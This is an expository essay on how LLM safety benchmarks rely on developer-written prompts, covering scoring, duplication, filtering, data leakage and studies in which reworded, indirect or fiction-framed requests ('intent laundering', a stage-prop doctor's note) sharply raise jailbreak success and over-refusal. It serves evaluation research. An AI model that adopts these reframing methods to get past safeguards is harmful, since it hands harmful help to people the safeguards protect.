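# Why safety evaluations drift toward the phrasings developers themselves wrote

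## What a safety score is and whose words it rests on

A safety evaluation of a language model tests how the model responds when someone asks it for help with something harmful, such as fraud or harassment. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside researchers run their own afterwards. The published result is usually the percentage of harmful requests that the model handled safely. The requests mostly come from the team that built the model, its safeguards (measures meant to stop it causing harm) or the benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring them). Sometimes a language model writes them, working from that team's examples. Other people word such requests differently, and researchers disagree about how far the percentage would fall if the test used their wording.

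In an invented example, a benchmark author might request a forged doctor's note by writing, "Write a fraudulent medical certificate that deceives an employer." Someone who wants the note and has never seen a benchmark would more likely type, "boss wants a drs note for monday, i wasnt even ill lol, can you do one that looks legit". A person who expects the model to refuse might instead ask for a stage prop, the note that a character in a play hands to his manager.

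All of these requests are for the same piece of paper. The benchmark author's sentence is an author-written prompt. It is also a canonical prompt, the single standard wording in which a benchmark states a request. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses "canonical" for the usual practice of testing each harmful request in one English version. The message about Monday is natural phrasing, the wording people use when they want something and are not writing a test. The stage prop request is an adversarial rewrite, a request reworded or reframed so that a safeguard is less likely to refuse it.

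Natural phrasing and adversarial rewrites have different purposes, but they are easy to confuse because both depart from the benchmark's wording and neither needs a word like "fraudulent". The employee with the Monday problem hides nothing (he admits he wasn't ill) and gives no thought to safeguards, whereas the would-be playwright chose the play because a plain request might fail. Attackers also keep the rewrites that work and discard the rest, so a failure rate on adversarial rewrites measures how well a model resists people who are trying to beat it. That rate is a poor guide to how often the model fails with people who simply ask.

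Some other terms recur in this literature. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the prompt asks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking as writing and submitting prompts intended to get past a system's safeguards and make it produce harmful content. Red-teaming is a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for a system's weaknesses, often for inputs that make it misbehave. A guard model is a separate classifier that screens for harmful content. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, describes several that read both the user's prompt and the model's reply and label each safe or unsafe. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request.

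### From a list of harms to a percentage

Much of the debate over wording draws on three public benchmarks. AdvBench, introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), is a set of short harmful instructions, 500 by that paper's count and 520 by later counts. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and a standard scoring procedure. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) provides 313 forbidden prompts in six categories and a rubric that grades how useful each answer would be to a wrongdoer. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or one of their main derivatives, in which they include StrongREJECT.

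HarmBench illustrates how a safety score is produced. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 condense the acceptable use policies of four AI companies into one summary of harms. Using that summary as a guide, several of them wrote the behaviours by hand, and they removed or altered any that many people might want for innocent reasons. In a test run, the model receives each behaviour either as written or reworked by an attack method, and generates a reply of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A judge then decides whether the reply exhibits the behaviour. For everything except copyright violations, the judge is a version of the Llama 2 language model that the team trained for the purpose. The attack success rate is the number of replies judged to exhibit the behaviour divided by the number of test prompts, and the safe rate is 100% minus that figure.

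"Attack success rate" is an unfortunate name, since researchers also use it when nobody has attacked the model. The difference is easy to miss once a benchmark is well known. HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, sends HarmBench's 400 text behaviours directly to each model and grades the replies with its own classifier. The original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to them, according to the *HarmBench* page from AIMS, a Stanford lab that compiles benchmark results. The same page lists results for 81 models and marks the benchmark as saturated, which normally means that scores are too close to the top to tell models apart. A score labelled HarmBench can therefore describe responses either to the sentences the benchmark's creators wrote or to deliberate attacks.

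The judge matters as much as the prompts do. Mazeika and colleagues count a reply as a failure if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, so malware that would never run still counts. That rule separates what the model is willing to do from what it is able to do. Souly and colleagues want both, and their rubric works like this:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 if the model declined and 0 if it did not. The judge also rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the scoring rescales each rating to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness therefore scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that agrees to help but gives no information.

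Cruder judges search the reply for stock refusal phrases and label it unsafe if they find none. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of judge to attacks that translate requests into little-used languages. The attacks' success rate was 96.0% under phrase-matching and 2.7% under a judge following the StrongREJECT instructions. Even two language-model judges can disagree on hard cases. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of model behaviour, found that the correlation between two judges was 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance on borderline replies. Comparing a benchmark score from one judge with a score on reworded prompts from another would therefore be close to worthless.

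A safety score also depends on the number of tries. If a model has a 1% chance of giving an unsafe response each time it receives a prompt, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe response in K tries is 1 − 0.99^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance on one try becomes roughly 60% over 90 tries, though the model is no more dangerous per try. A rewrite tried 90 times will therefore look worse than an original prompt tried once, even if the rewording itself has no effect.

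A model can also earn a perfect safety score by refusing everything. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) checks for this with 250 harmless prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It counts both full refusals and partial ones, where the model objects to the question and then answers it. Developers now report over-refusal too. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests sent as a single message, with over-refusal among the lowest of any recent model. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was better than its predecessor at both handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals. XSTest's prompts are also author-written, so an over-refusal rate depends on somebody's choice of words, just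 as an unsafe rate does.

### The unsafe rate and the phrasing gap

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, which has no definite value until someone specifies a distribution of harmful prompts, a criterion for what counts as a successful attack, and the conditions of the test. The benchmark's list of prompts stands in for the distribution, and the judge for the criterion. Changing the distribution changes the probability being estimated, even if the model and the judge stay the same.

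Their distribution covers whole prompts. For questions about wording it helps to separate what people ask for from how they put it. Fix a set of n requests, and let D be a source of wordings for them, which might be the benchmark's authors, the users of a product or a team of attackers. The unsafe rate for that source is

R(D) = (1/n) × Σ (average of u over wordings of request i from D)

where the sum runs over the n requests and u is 1 if the response to a wording is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Suppose users put one request in five equally common ways and the model fails on two of them. That request contributes 0.4 to the sum. A benchmark with a single canonical prompt for the same request, tried once, can only contribute 0 or 1, and which of them it contributes may depend on the sentence its author happened to write.

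The phrasing gap is then a subtraction:

phrasing gap = R(target) − R(author)

The target is whatever kind of phrasing the evaluator cares about. A gap for natural phrasing and a gap for adversarial rewrites measure different things, so evaluators should state which one they are reporting. The gap is negative if a model is more careful with other people's wording than with the benchmark's. It isolates the effect of wording only if everything else stays the same, including the requests, the judge, the model's settings and the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken letting these vary to running a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

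R(D) gives every request equal weight, which is debatable because real users may make some requests thousands of times more often than others. Equal weights work for comparing wordings, but not for predicting how many unsafe responses a deployed model will produce.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 harmful requests, each worded by the benchmark's authors. The model gives unsafe responses to 8 of them, so R(author) is 4%. The evaluator then asks people outside the team to put the same 200 requests in their own words. These rewordings are held-out prompts, meaning they played no part in building the model or its safeguards. The model gives unsafe responses to 30 of them, so R(target) is 15% and the phrasing gap is 11 percentage points.

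The model's failures rose from 8 to 30, a 3.75-fold increase. Its safe rate fell from 96% to 85%, a drop that looks modest and that a reader skimming a table of scores might miss. If a deployed model received 100,000 requests like these, its developer would expect 4,000 unsafe responses based on the authors' wording and 15,000 based on the outsiders'.

Either the ratio or the gap can mislead on its own. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is a fourfold increase, a larger ratio than in the example, yet it adds only 3 unsafe responses per thousand requests. A rise from 40% to 51% has the same 11-point gap as the example, but failures increase by only a little more than a quarter, and the model was already plainly unsafe. The ratio is also unstable when the starting count is small. If the judge had passed one of the 8 original failures, the ratio would have risen from 3.75 to about 4.3, while the gap would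 have changed by half a point. With 200 requests, the 95% confidence interval around the 4% runs from about 2% to 8%, so the ratio is only a rough estimate.

The two figures don't show which requests failed, and the 30 failures need not include the original 8. Perhaps 5 requests fail in both wordings, 25 fail only in the outsiders' and 3 fail only in the authors'. The gap of 22 would then be 25 new failures minus 3 improvements, and 33 requests would have at least one wording that draws an unsafe response.

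Researchers who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what follows from it. Golchin and Wetter hold that models react more to openly negative words than to harmful aims, so the standard benchmarks make models look safer than they are. Zhou and colleagues treat the result from a single wording as one imprecise measurement, and want every score to include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of wording. Others would measure failure rates only on production traffic, the conversations users have with a deployed model, where OpenAI already finds some of its test requests. One could also argue for leaving the tests much as they are, because they are meant to expose weaknesses and, as Mazeika and colleagues stress, to compare models and attacks under identical conditions, and neither purpose requires prompts that sound like ordinary users.

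## How developers' own wording gets into the tests

Safety tests usually use prompts written by the tests' own developers. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 70 were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Another 26 consist of templates with slots for different words. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 were generated entirely by language models. Very few datasets contain natural exchanges between users and models.

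Researchers outside safety also write their own test items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 language-model benchmarks on all subjects. Developers had handcrafted at least some items in 43.3% of them, reused items from earlier benchmarks in 42.6% and generated items with language models in 31.2%, and many had used more than one of these methods. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. But a researcher who needs arithmetic questions can take them from a school exam, while one who needs fraudulent requests often has to make them up because no equivalent exam exists.

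### The first examples

StrongREJECT, like HarmBench, began with a list of harms drawn from AI companies' usage policies. Someone then had to write requests to fit each entry. Developers write training prompts in much the same way. For example, *LLM360 K2* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model, describes how the model's developers extended a published list of 60 kinds of harmful content to more than 120. Six annotators then wrote about 1,200 seeds (original requests that can be turned into other versions), or roughly ten per category and 200 per annotator.

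Annotators who write prompts to fit a category probably borrow the category's vocabulary. An annotator assigned "fraud" has to write something a colleague will recognise as fraud, and the quickest way is to use the word. An employee who wants a doctor's note for Monday has no reason to use it. Templates narrow the wording further. HolisticBias, a test of social bias covered in the *SafetyPrompts* review, generates its 459,800 test cases from only 26 sentence templates and around 600 descriptive terms.

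An author's phrasing can change what a test measures. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for innocent-looking training data that makes a model behave badly in some unrelated way, such as encouraging people to drive after drinking. The prompts in an early version of their drunk-driving test asked for permission to drive. The team found that a model could score highly just by reassuring the user about anything, so the test could not distinguish a model that endorsed drunk driving from one that had become generally agreeable.

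So Ye and colleagues rewrote the prompts. Of the 80 new ones, 48 ask about commutes, road trips, nights out or unwinding after work without mentioning drinking and driving, so a model shows the behaviour only if it brings up the idea itself. Another 20 still ask directly or attempt a jailbreak. The original wording could make a model look worse than it was, so author-written prompts don't always make models look better. The replacements are also author-written. They correct a mismatch between the prompts and the behaviour Ye and colleagues had in mind, which is a different problem from a mismatch between the prompts and the way people talk.

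### Imitation by crowdworkers and language models

An author who wants thousands of test items will often write a handful and have crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) or a language model produce the rest. Years before the current safety benchmarks existed, researchers studied how this affects collections of questions and short texts that test reading and reasoning.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked at three such datasets. In OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and the most productive of them wrote 24% of the total. BERT, a language model from 2018, learned to recognise that person's questions from the text alone, with an F1 score of 0.8 out of 1. (F1 combines the share of the writer's questions that the model found with the share of its guesses that were right.) The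 team then trained BERT on questions by some writers and tested it on questions by others. For five groups of unseen writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random split of the same size.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the unseen writers had simply written harder questions. They took the most productive writers one at a time and moved a small share of each writer's questions from the test set into the training set. If the questions were hard in themselves, this should have made little difference, but accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and on a second dataset, CommonsenseQA. It hardly changed on the third, MNLI, which had 402,517 examples from 380 writers and a more even division of labour. Writers' habits evidently matter most when a few people write most of a small dataset, and safety benchmarks are nearly always small.

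Crowdworkers' habits of wording may begin with the instructions they are given. For *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues collected the example questions that the creators of 14 benchmarks had shown to their crowdworkers. They identified the most common word pattern in each set of examples, such as opening with "how long". On average, that pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the questions the crowdworkers then wrote. In one benchmark's section on the duration of events, all three examples were "how long" questions, as were 87.6% of the questions crowdworkers wrote.

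That correlation proves little by itself, because "how long" is also the obvious way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment with ten participants, who wrote questions for two tasks, in one version with examples in the instructions and in another without:

| Task and pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of events: "how long" | 68% | 38% |
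| Working out whom a text refers to: "what is the name" | 32% | 8% |

This is the most direct evidence that examples shape wording, because the experimenters varied the examples. The effect is limited, though, since more than half of the "how long" questions would probably have appeared anyway. The percentages are also rough, because there were ten participants, all graduate students in language processing.

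The effect on scores was smaller than the effect on wording. When Parmar and colleagues trained models on complete datasets, a smaller model scored about 7% lower on questions outside the dominant pattern, and a larger one scored about 3% lower. All of this work predates current systems, and none of it concerns harmful requests. The safest finding to carry over is that people copy the examples they see. It would take separate evidence to show whether a modern model's refusals depend on the copied pattern.

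Language models also imitate examples, and they have replaced crowdworkers in much of this work. According to Souly and colleagues, a language model generated AdvBench. In one case from the *SafetyPrompts* review, researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 200 harmful questions, and the result resembled a set that people had written. A machine-written test can therefore have much the same style as one written by researchers.

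### What the filters keep

After collecting candidate prompts, researchers discard the unsuitable ones. HarmBench, for example, excluded requests that might be innocent. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) argues that jailbreak datasets should include only content that most, if not all, developers consider harmful, because otherwise a test penalises developers for content they allow on purpose. The paper objects, for instance, to AdvBench's questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places.

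Filtering prompts for rater agreement is sensible for comparing models, but it probably favours open statements of harmful intent. A rater usually sees one sentence and has to decide from it whether the request is harmful. Raters will disagree if the harm depends on who is asking, or if an innocent person might choose the same words. They will agree much more easily about a sentence that states a criminal purpose. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have compared the wording of discarded and retained prompts, but I think few people who have labelled data would dispute it.

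The influence is easier to see when prompts are chosen because models refuse them. Souly and colleagues kept only prompts that the latest models from the major providers refused. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, had GPT-4 generate harmful prompts and kept 317 that neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude v1.3 would answer. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for over-refusal, applied the same criterion when generating its harmful seeds, by asking a language model for batches of 20 prompts that would make language models refuse, in categories such as deception and privacy.

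Suppose a team applies such a filter to 100 candidate prompts, 60 of which state the harm openly and 40 of which leave it implied. The model refuses 57 of the open prompts and 20 of the others, for an overall refusal rate of 77%. If the team keeps only the refused prompts, it removes every wording the model failed on. The refusal rate on the finished benchmark is then 100%, and the share of open prompts has grown from 60% to 74%.

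Filtering prompts this way is reasonable for jailbreak research, because an attack can only be shown to work on a request that the model would otherwise refuse. It becomes a problem when someone later sends the remaining prompts to a model without any attack and treats the refusals as evidence of general safety.

### Repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench

Imitation and filtering should leave traces in the finished text, and Golchin and Wetter looked for them. They combined AdvBench with 200 HarmBench requests and plotted the 40 most frequent single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. Many were what they call triggering cues, expressions with openly negative or sensitive associations. Some cues, such as "steal confidential information", are negative in themselves, while others, such as "without getting caught", use ordinary words that reveal harmful intent in context.

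Golchin and Wetter's plots leave out common instruction words like "write", "generate" and "provide", so if anything they understate how formulaic the prompts are. Golchin and Wetter also maintain that even minimally capable wrongdoers rarely use the kind of overt language found in the prompts. This is plausible, but the word counts can't confirm it because they include no sample of wrongdoers' messages.

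They also measured how often the prompts repeat one another. A small language model turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two embeddings a and b, the measure is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom removes the effect of the lists' overall size. Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score around 0. The researchers call two prompts duplicates if their score reaches a threshold. At 0.95 they accept only very close matches, and at 0.85 they also accept looser ones. A score of 0.95 does not mean that two prompts share 95% of their words.

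More than 45% of AdvBench's prompts had a near-duplicate at the 0.95 threshold, and more than 11% had one at 0.99, which is close to an exact copy. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, meaning no other prompt in the dataset came that close. In an equally large sample that Golchin and Wetter drew from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, nearly 94% were unique at 0.85.

The comparison is a little unfair to AdvBench because its prompts are single short instructions, and short instructions with the same opening tend to score as similar. A GSM8K problem usually runs to several sentences and has its own characters and quantities. But Golchin and Wetter chose their embedding model partly to limit this effect, and the gap is very wide. Other researchers found the repetition without using embeddings. Souly and colleagues counted 24 prompts among AdvBench's 520 that ask for bomb-making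 instructions, and Beyer and colleagues describe the prompts in AdvBench and XSTest as highly repetitive in structure.

HarmBench, which people wrote by hand, had much less duplication than AdvBench. At a threshold of 0.85, 16% of its prompts were duplicates, compared with 3.5% of a GSM8K sample of the same size. When Golchin and Wetter prepared the two datasets for their own experiments, they kept one prompt from each group of duplicates at a threshold of 0.9. This left all 200 HarmBench prompts but only 207 of the 520 in AdvBench.

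Duplicates distort a score even if every prompt is realistic. The 24 bomb prompts determine 4.6% of an AdvBench score, and a model that has learned to refuse that one request gets credit 24 times. Small samples can make the distortion worse. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used as few as 40 or 50 prompts, often with little explanation of how the researchers had picked them. A random sample of 50 AdvBench prompts would include about two versions of the bomb request on average.

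### Prompts that move between benchmarks

Safety datasets increasingly reuse older data. In the *SafetyPrompts* review, 23.3% of the datasets from 2023 did so, compared with 57.6% (34 of 59) from 2024. Ten of those 34 contained only older material. Röttger and colleagues take the shift as a sign that the field is maturing, which is fair, since using a known dataset saves effort and lets people compare results. But reuse also means that one team's phrasing can appear in tests that look independent.

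*Jailbroken* is an early example. Besides their 317 generated prompts, Wei and colleagues assembled a curated set of 32. They took 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, using every harmful prompt it gave as an example. They adapted the other 16 from Anthropic's red-teaming data, a collection of conversations in which crowdworkers tried to make a model misbehave. Because the test sent only one message at a time, the researchers had to rewrite what a crowdworker had said over several turns as a single request in their own words.

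StrongREJECT's creators knew AdvBench's faults well and wrote about 70% of their 313 prompts themselves, but they took some from older collections, including AdvBench and an OpenAI system card (a report published with a model). Golchin and Wetter found 25 prompts taken directly from AdvBench and removed them before using StrongREJECT as a further check on their results. A researcher who reported scores on both benchmarks without removing them would count the same 25 prompts twice.

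In the original HarmBench evaluation, Mazeika and colleagues applied attacks that varied the wording of the prompts. The HELM leaderboard keeps the prompts but leaves out the attacks, so every model on it answers the same canonical prompts.

Pooling several benchmarks adds less variety than the number of prompts suggests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) combined 1,973 prompts from HarmBench, AdvBench, StrongREJECT, OR-Bench and SorryBench. Removing prompts that appeared in more than one source eliminated only 27, leaving 1,946. Golchin and Wetter's looser definition of a duplicate would have removed more than 300 from AdvBench alone, so most of the near-copies must still have been in the pool.

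### Shared sources for training and testing

A repetitive test matters more when the model has already seen similar prompts, and training prompts often come from similar sources. LLM360 K2's developers added two public datasets to the seeds their annotators had written: HarmfulQA, whose 1,960 prompts are meant for evaluating and improving safety, and ToxicChat, whose 10,166 entries are meant for evaluating moderation systems. Anyone who later tested K2 on either dataset would be testing it on its own training material.

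Wei and colleagues chose their 32 curated prompts partly because developers had used such examples to inform safety training. This suited their study because a jailbreak that works on a familiar request has succeeded where the model's defences should be strongest. The same familiarity makes the prompts less useful for a plain safety test, since a refusal could come from recognising the harm or from training on similar sentences, and the score would be the same either way. Guard models trained on public prompts have the same problem.

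Beyer and colleagues demonstrated the problem by using prompts from one dataset to train a model to resist attacks. The model appeared more robust when they tested it on the same dataset or a similar one, because patterns in the test data had leaked into the training. They recommend fixed, separate sets for training and testing, with new held-out prompts released at regular intervals. Geva and colleagues had gone further in 2019, proposing that different people write the two sets, because separating them is not enough if the same annotators wrote both.

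Developers disclose too little for outsiders to know how often one team writes both. Röttger and colleagues checked the publications that accompanied 29 leading models as of July 2024. Sixteen reported safety results, and 11 of those relied at least partly on undisclosed data. Golchin and Wetter suspect that the private tests rely on the same cues as the public ones, since rewrites designed around public prompts also worked on commercial models. This evidence is indirect, because a company's models might fail on those rewrites even if its private prompts were far more varied than AdvBench.

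### Why researchers keep doing it

The practices are well documented because researchers describe them in their methods sections. The motives are harder to establish, but the best documented is saving money and computation. Wei and colleagues tried only their strongest attacks on the 317 generated prompts, citing the expense of queries and annotation. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one common attack, at its default settings, needs 256,000 passes through the model for every prompt. When each prompt takes that much computation, a short list that somebody else has already written and checked is attractive. However, nobody has shown that cheaper computing would lead researchers to collect more natural prompts.

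Developers probably also reuse existing prompts to keep their results comparable. Beyer and colleagues report that even leading companies with large internal datasets publish results on public benchmarks so that readers can compare them with academic work. A new set of prompts, however realistic, has no earlier scores for comparison. Röttger and colleagues criticise safety datasets for failing to reflect real use, but also call for more standardised evaluation. These aims partly conflict, because a standard test needs stable prompts, which eventually become familiar.

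Publication incentives are the most speculative explanation. Reviewers may expect a well-known benchmark, which would reward reuse. But a new dataset also counts as a publication, and researchers released 59 new safety datasets in 2024. A researcher can satisfy both incentives by taking prompts from an older dataset, adding templates or machine-written variations, and publishing the result under a new name.

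## The view that refusals follow wording and scores are inflated

Some researchers believe that models refuse benchmark prompts mainly because the prompts sound like requests they learned to refuse in training. If so, a low attack success rate would show that a model recognises certain vocabulary, but would be a poor guide to how it handles the same aims when they are worded differently. Golchin (2026), in *The AI safety illusion*, calls this a "measurement failure" and argues that benchmarks overestimate safety because models have adapted to artificial cues instead of learning to detect malicious intent.

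The standard benchmarks can't show whether refusals follow wording, because a model would refuse their openly harmful prompts whether it understood the harm or had only learned which words to avoid. To find out which, researchers have to vary the wording and the aim of a request separately. If refusals follow wording, models should answer harmful requests that lack alarming words and refuse harmless requests that contain them.

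Whether a score is inflated also depends on what it is compared with. Golchin and Wetter's claim is about adversarial rewrites. They have in mind real attackers, who in their account hide their aims, choose their words carefully and write prompts unlike everyday messages. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, consider the kind of prompt a model would meet in typical use, so evidence for one claim doesn't automatically support the other.

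### What single words do

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests how a model could come to rely on wording. In safety training, developers train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Those requests also contain harmless material, such as an everyday event or an appeal for help, and the model can learn to refuse that too. The paper calls the harmless parts that lead to refusals "refusal triggers". The researchers extracted triggers from training requests and rephrased them in stages, and the model refused them less often as they became less like the originals. Because the triggers are harmless, this is direct evidence about over-refusal but only indirect evidence about harmful requests.

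The large audit in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* also suggests that refusals follow wording. Several models refused many more of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which use the vocabulary of harmful requests, than of those in OR-Bench.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how a single word affects refusals in eight open models, all small by current standards. They took 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered and added one unrelated harmful word to the end of each. Adding the word raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model, although the request had not changed.

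The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues took harmful prompts that the models refused and replaced the most alarming word, usually the one that named the harm, with a neutral synonym. Refusal rates fell by 8 to 23 points, so the models still refused most of the prompts, and the replies were barely more harmful. For about a quarter of the prompts, no synonym kept the meaning without the association with harm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations should control for vocabulary.

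*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a result that counts against the strongest version of this view. It compares AdvBench prompts with and without common trigger words. One model refused every prompt in both groups. Another refused 66% of the prompts with trigger words and 59% of those without, but only 12% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so harm affected its refusals far more than vocabulary did. However, an AdvBench prompt without trigger words can still state its aim openly, and developers may have trained both models on prompts much like it. The comparison is therefore a good test of whether individual words matter, but it provides little evidence about requests that only imply their aim.

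### Ordinary-sounding questions

Three studies reworded whole benchmarks. Addepalli and colleagues used questions that sound fairly ordinary, Golchin and Wetter moved the requests into fictional settings, and Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, turned them into elaborate literary and scholarly exercises. The phrasing becomes less natural in that order.

The work by Addepalli and colleagues at Google DeepMind dates from December 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. They started from the 100 seeds in the JailbreakBench benchmark, 45 of which come from AdvBench and HarmBench. Language models generated about 1,000 related questions for each seed. The instructions did not mention evading refusal, and the researchers did not use the tested model's responses to improve the questions. The questions are short, averaging 101 characters against 86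 for the seeds, and have no role play or invented scenarios. The team reported an attack success rate of 82% on GPT-4 and 93% on GPT-3.5.

Those percentages count seeds, and the standard for counting a seed was generous. A seed was a success if at least one of its roughly 1,000 questions succeeded. The standard for each question was stricter, since the model had to give an unsafe response in at least three of four tries. Suppose a model fails on only 2 in every 1,000 questions, whatever the seed. If the failures are independent, the chance that a given seed counts as a success is

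1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 0.86

so a model that handled 99.8% of the questions safely would have an attack success rate of about 86%.

Addepalli and colleagues also tested plain paraphrases, again with about 1,000 per seed and the same scoring. The rates were 41% on GPT-4 and 66% on GPT-3.5. The related questions did better partly because they add details that aren't in the seed, which also takes them further from the original request.

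A further set of tests gives a better idea of how often the models failed. Here the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, to zero. They reported how many seeds had at least 1, 10 or 100 successful questions per 1,000, along with the average number of successes. The last column below converts that average to a percentage:

| Model and prompts | At least 1 success | At least 10 | At least 100 | Average share of prompts |
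|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, related questions | 89% | 68% | 8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrases | 67% | 38% | 6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-3.5, related questions | 99% | 89% | 53% | 12.3% |
| GPT-3.5, paraphrases | 92% | 84% | 69% | 26.4% |

GPT-4o gave no unsafe responses to the seeds, so its phrasing gap for the related questions was 3.6 percentage points, although the headline measure is 89%. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe responses to 29% of the seeds, so its gap was about −17 points for the related questions and −3 for the paraphrases. This may be partly because some related questions are milder than their seeds, and the judge had instructions to label a response safe if the question was not harmful.

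GPT-4o and two other recent models of the time refused every seed, while GPT-3.5 and two others failed on 11% to 35% of them. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the first group had seen the seeds in training. A model that had learned the seeds would refuse them and fail on some similar prompts, but so would a model that had become safer and still made occasional mistakes. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

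The study is good evidence that a model which refuses a benchmark sentence will usually fail on some ordinary question about the same subject, but not that such failures are common. Questions written without any aim of evasion did about as well as the leading deliberate attack on JailbreakBench's leaderboard, which had reached 78% on GPT-4 with the same limit of 1,000 queries per seed. No user wrote the questions, and the researchers' main check on naturalness was to have GPT-4o choose the most natural prompt from a list. It chose theirs for 96% of the seeds compared, but the alternatives were deliberate attacks, some of them containing strings of gibberish.

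*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) gives a more useful failure rate for undisguised requests. Karne took 647 harmful requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and Aegis 2.0 and used a blunt, a direct and an indirect version of each. One version was the original, and a language model wrote the other two. The indirect version implies the aim instead of stating it. Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once.

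| Version of the request | Answered, out of 647 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 12 | 1.9% |
| Original benchmark wording | 60 | 9.3% |
| Direct | 71 | 11.0% |
| Indirect | 340 | 52.6% |

Counting a success in any of eight tries raises all of these figures, but the same rule applies to every version, so the comparison is fair. The main results also held for a second model, Qwen3 32B. The benchmarks' own wording drew answers about as often as the direct version and much more often than the blunt one, so the benchmarks had not used the wording most likely to produce a refusal. Even so, changing their wording to an indirect version added 43 percentage points, a large effect for a change that involves no fiction or false pretext. This is the clearest support for the view that I know of, provided that the indirect versions really do ask for the same thing.

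### Requests moved into fiction

Golchin and Wetter, whose results are the most dramatic, use a procedure they call intent laundering. It replaces openly negative expressions with neutral ones and moves the request from the real world into an invented setting, while trying to keep the aim and all the relevant details. They wrote a few examples by hand, and GPT-5.1 then rewrote the rest using eight of them as a guide.

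They tested ten models on each of three benchmarks. The line-up included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o, Grok 4, GLM 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which they replaced with Claude Sonnet 4 on StrongREJECT because Anthropic had retired the older model. The figures below are mean attack success rates, with the lowest and highest model in brackets:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Original wording | After one rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
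| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% (0 to 17.87%) | 87.54% (79.71 to 95.65%) |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% (0.5 to 36%) | 79.10% (70.5 to 89%) |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% (0 to 20.49%) | 88.06% (73.96 to 96.53%) |

These rates are shares of individual prompts, with one rewrite per request, unlike the 82% and 93% from 2024. They also don't depend on a few weak models, since the lowest rate after rewriting on any benchmark was 70.5%, for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GLM 5.1 on HarmBench. A response to a rewrite had to be both unsafe and practical to count, while a response to an original request only had to be unsafe. The practicality requirement lowered the means by less than two points.

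The original scores were also a poor guide to performance on the rewrites. On HarmBench, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best results with the original wording, at 0.5% each, but the two worst on the rewrites, at 89% and 83%. Grok 4 had by far the worst original score, 36%, but ranked in the middle on the rewrites, at 80%. With 200 prompts, a difference of a few points between models could easily be chance, but if the original scores measured a general ability to recognise harm, the best models should have kept at least some of their lead.

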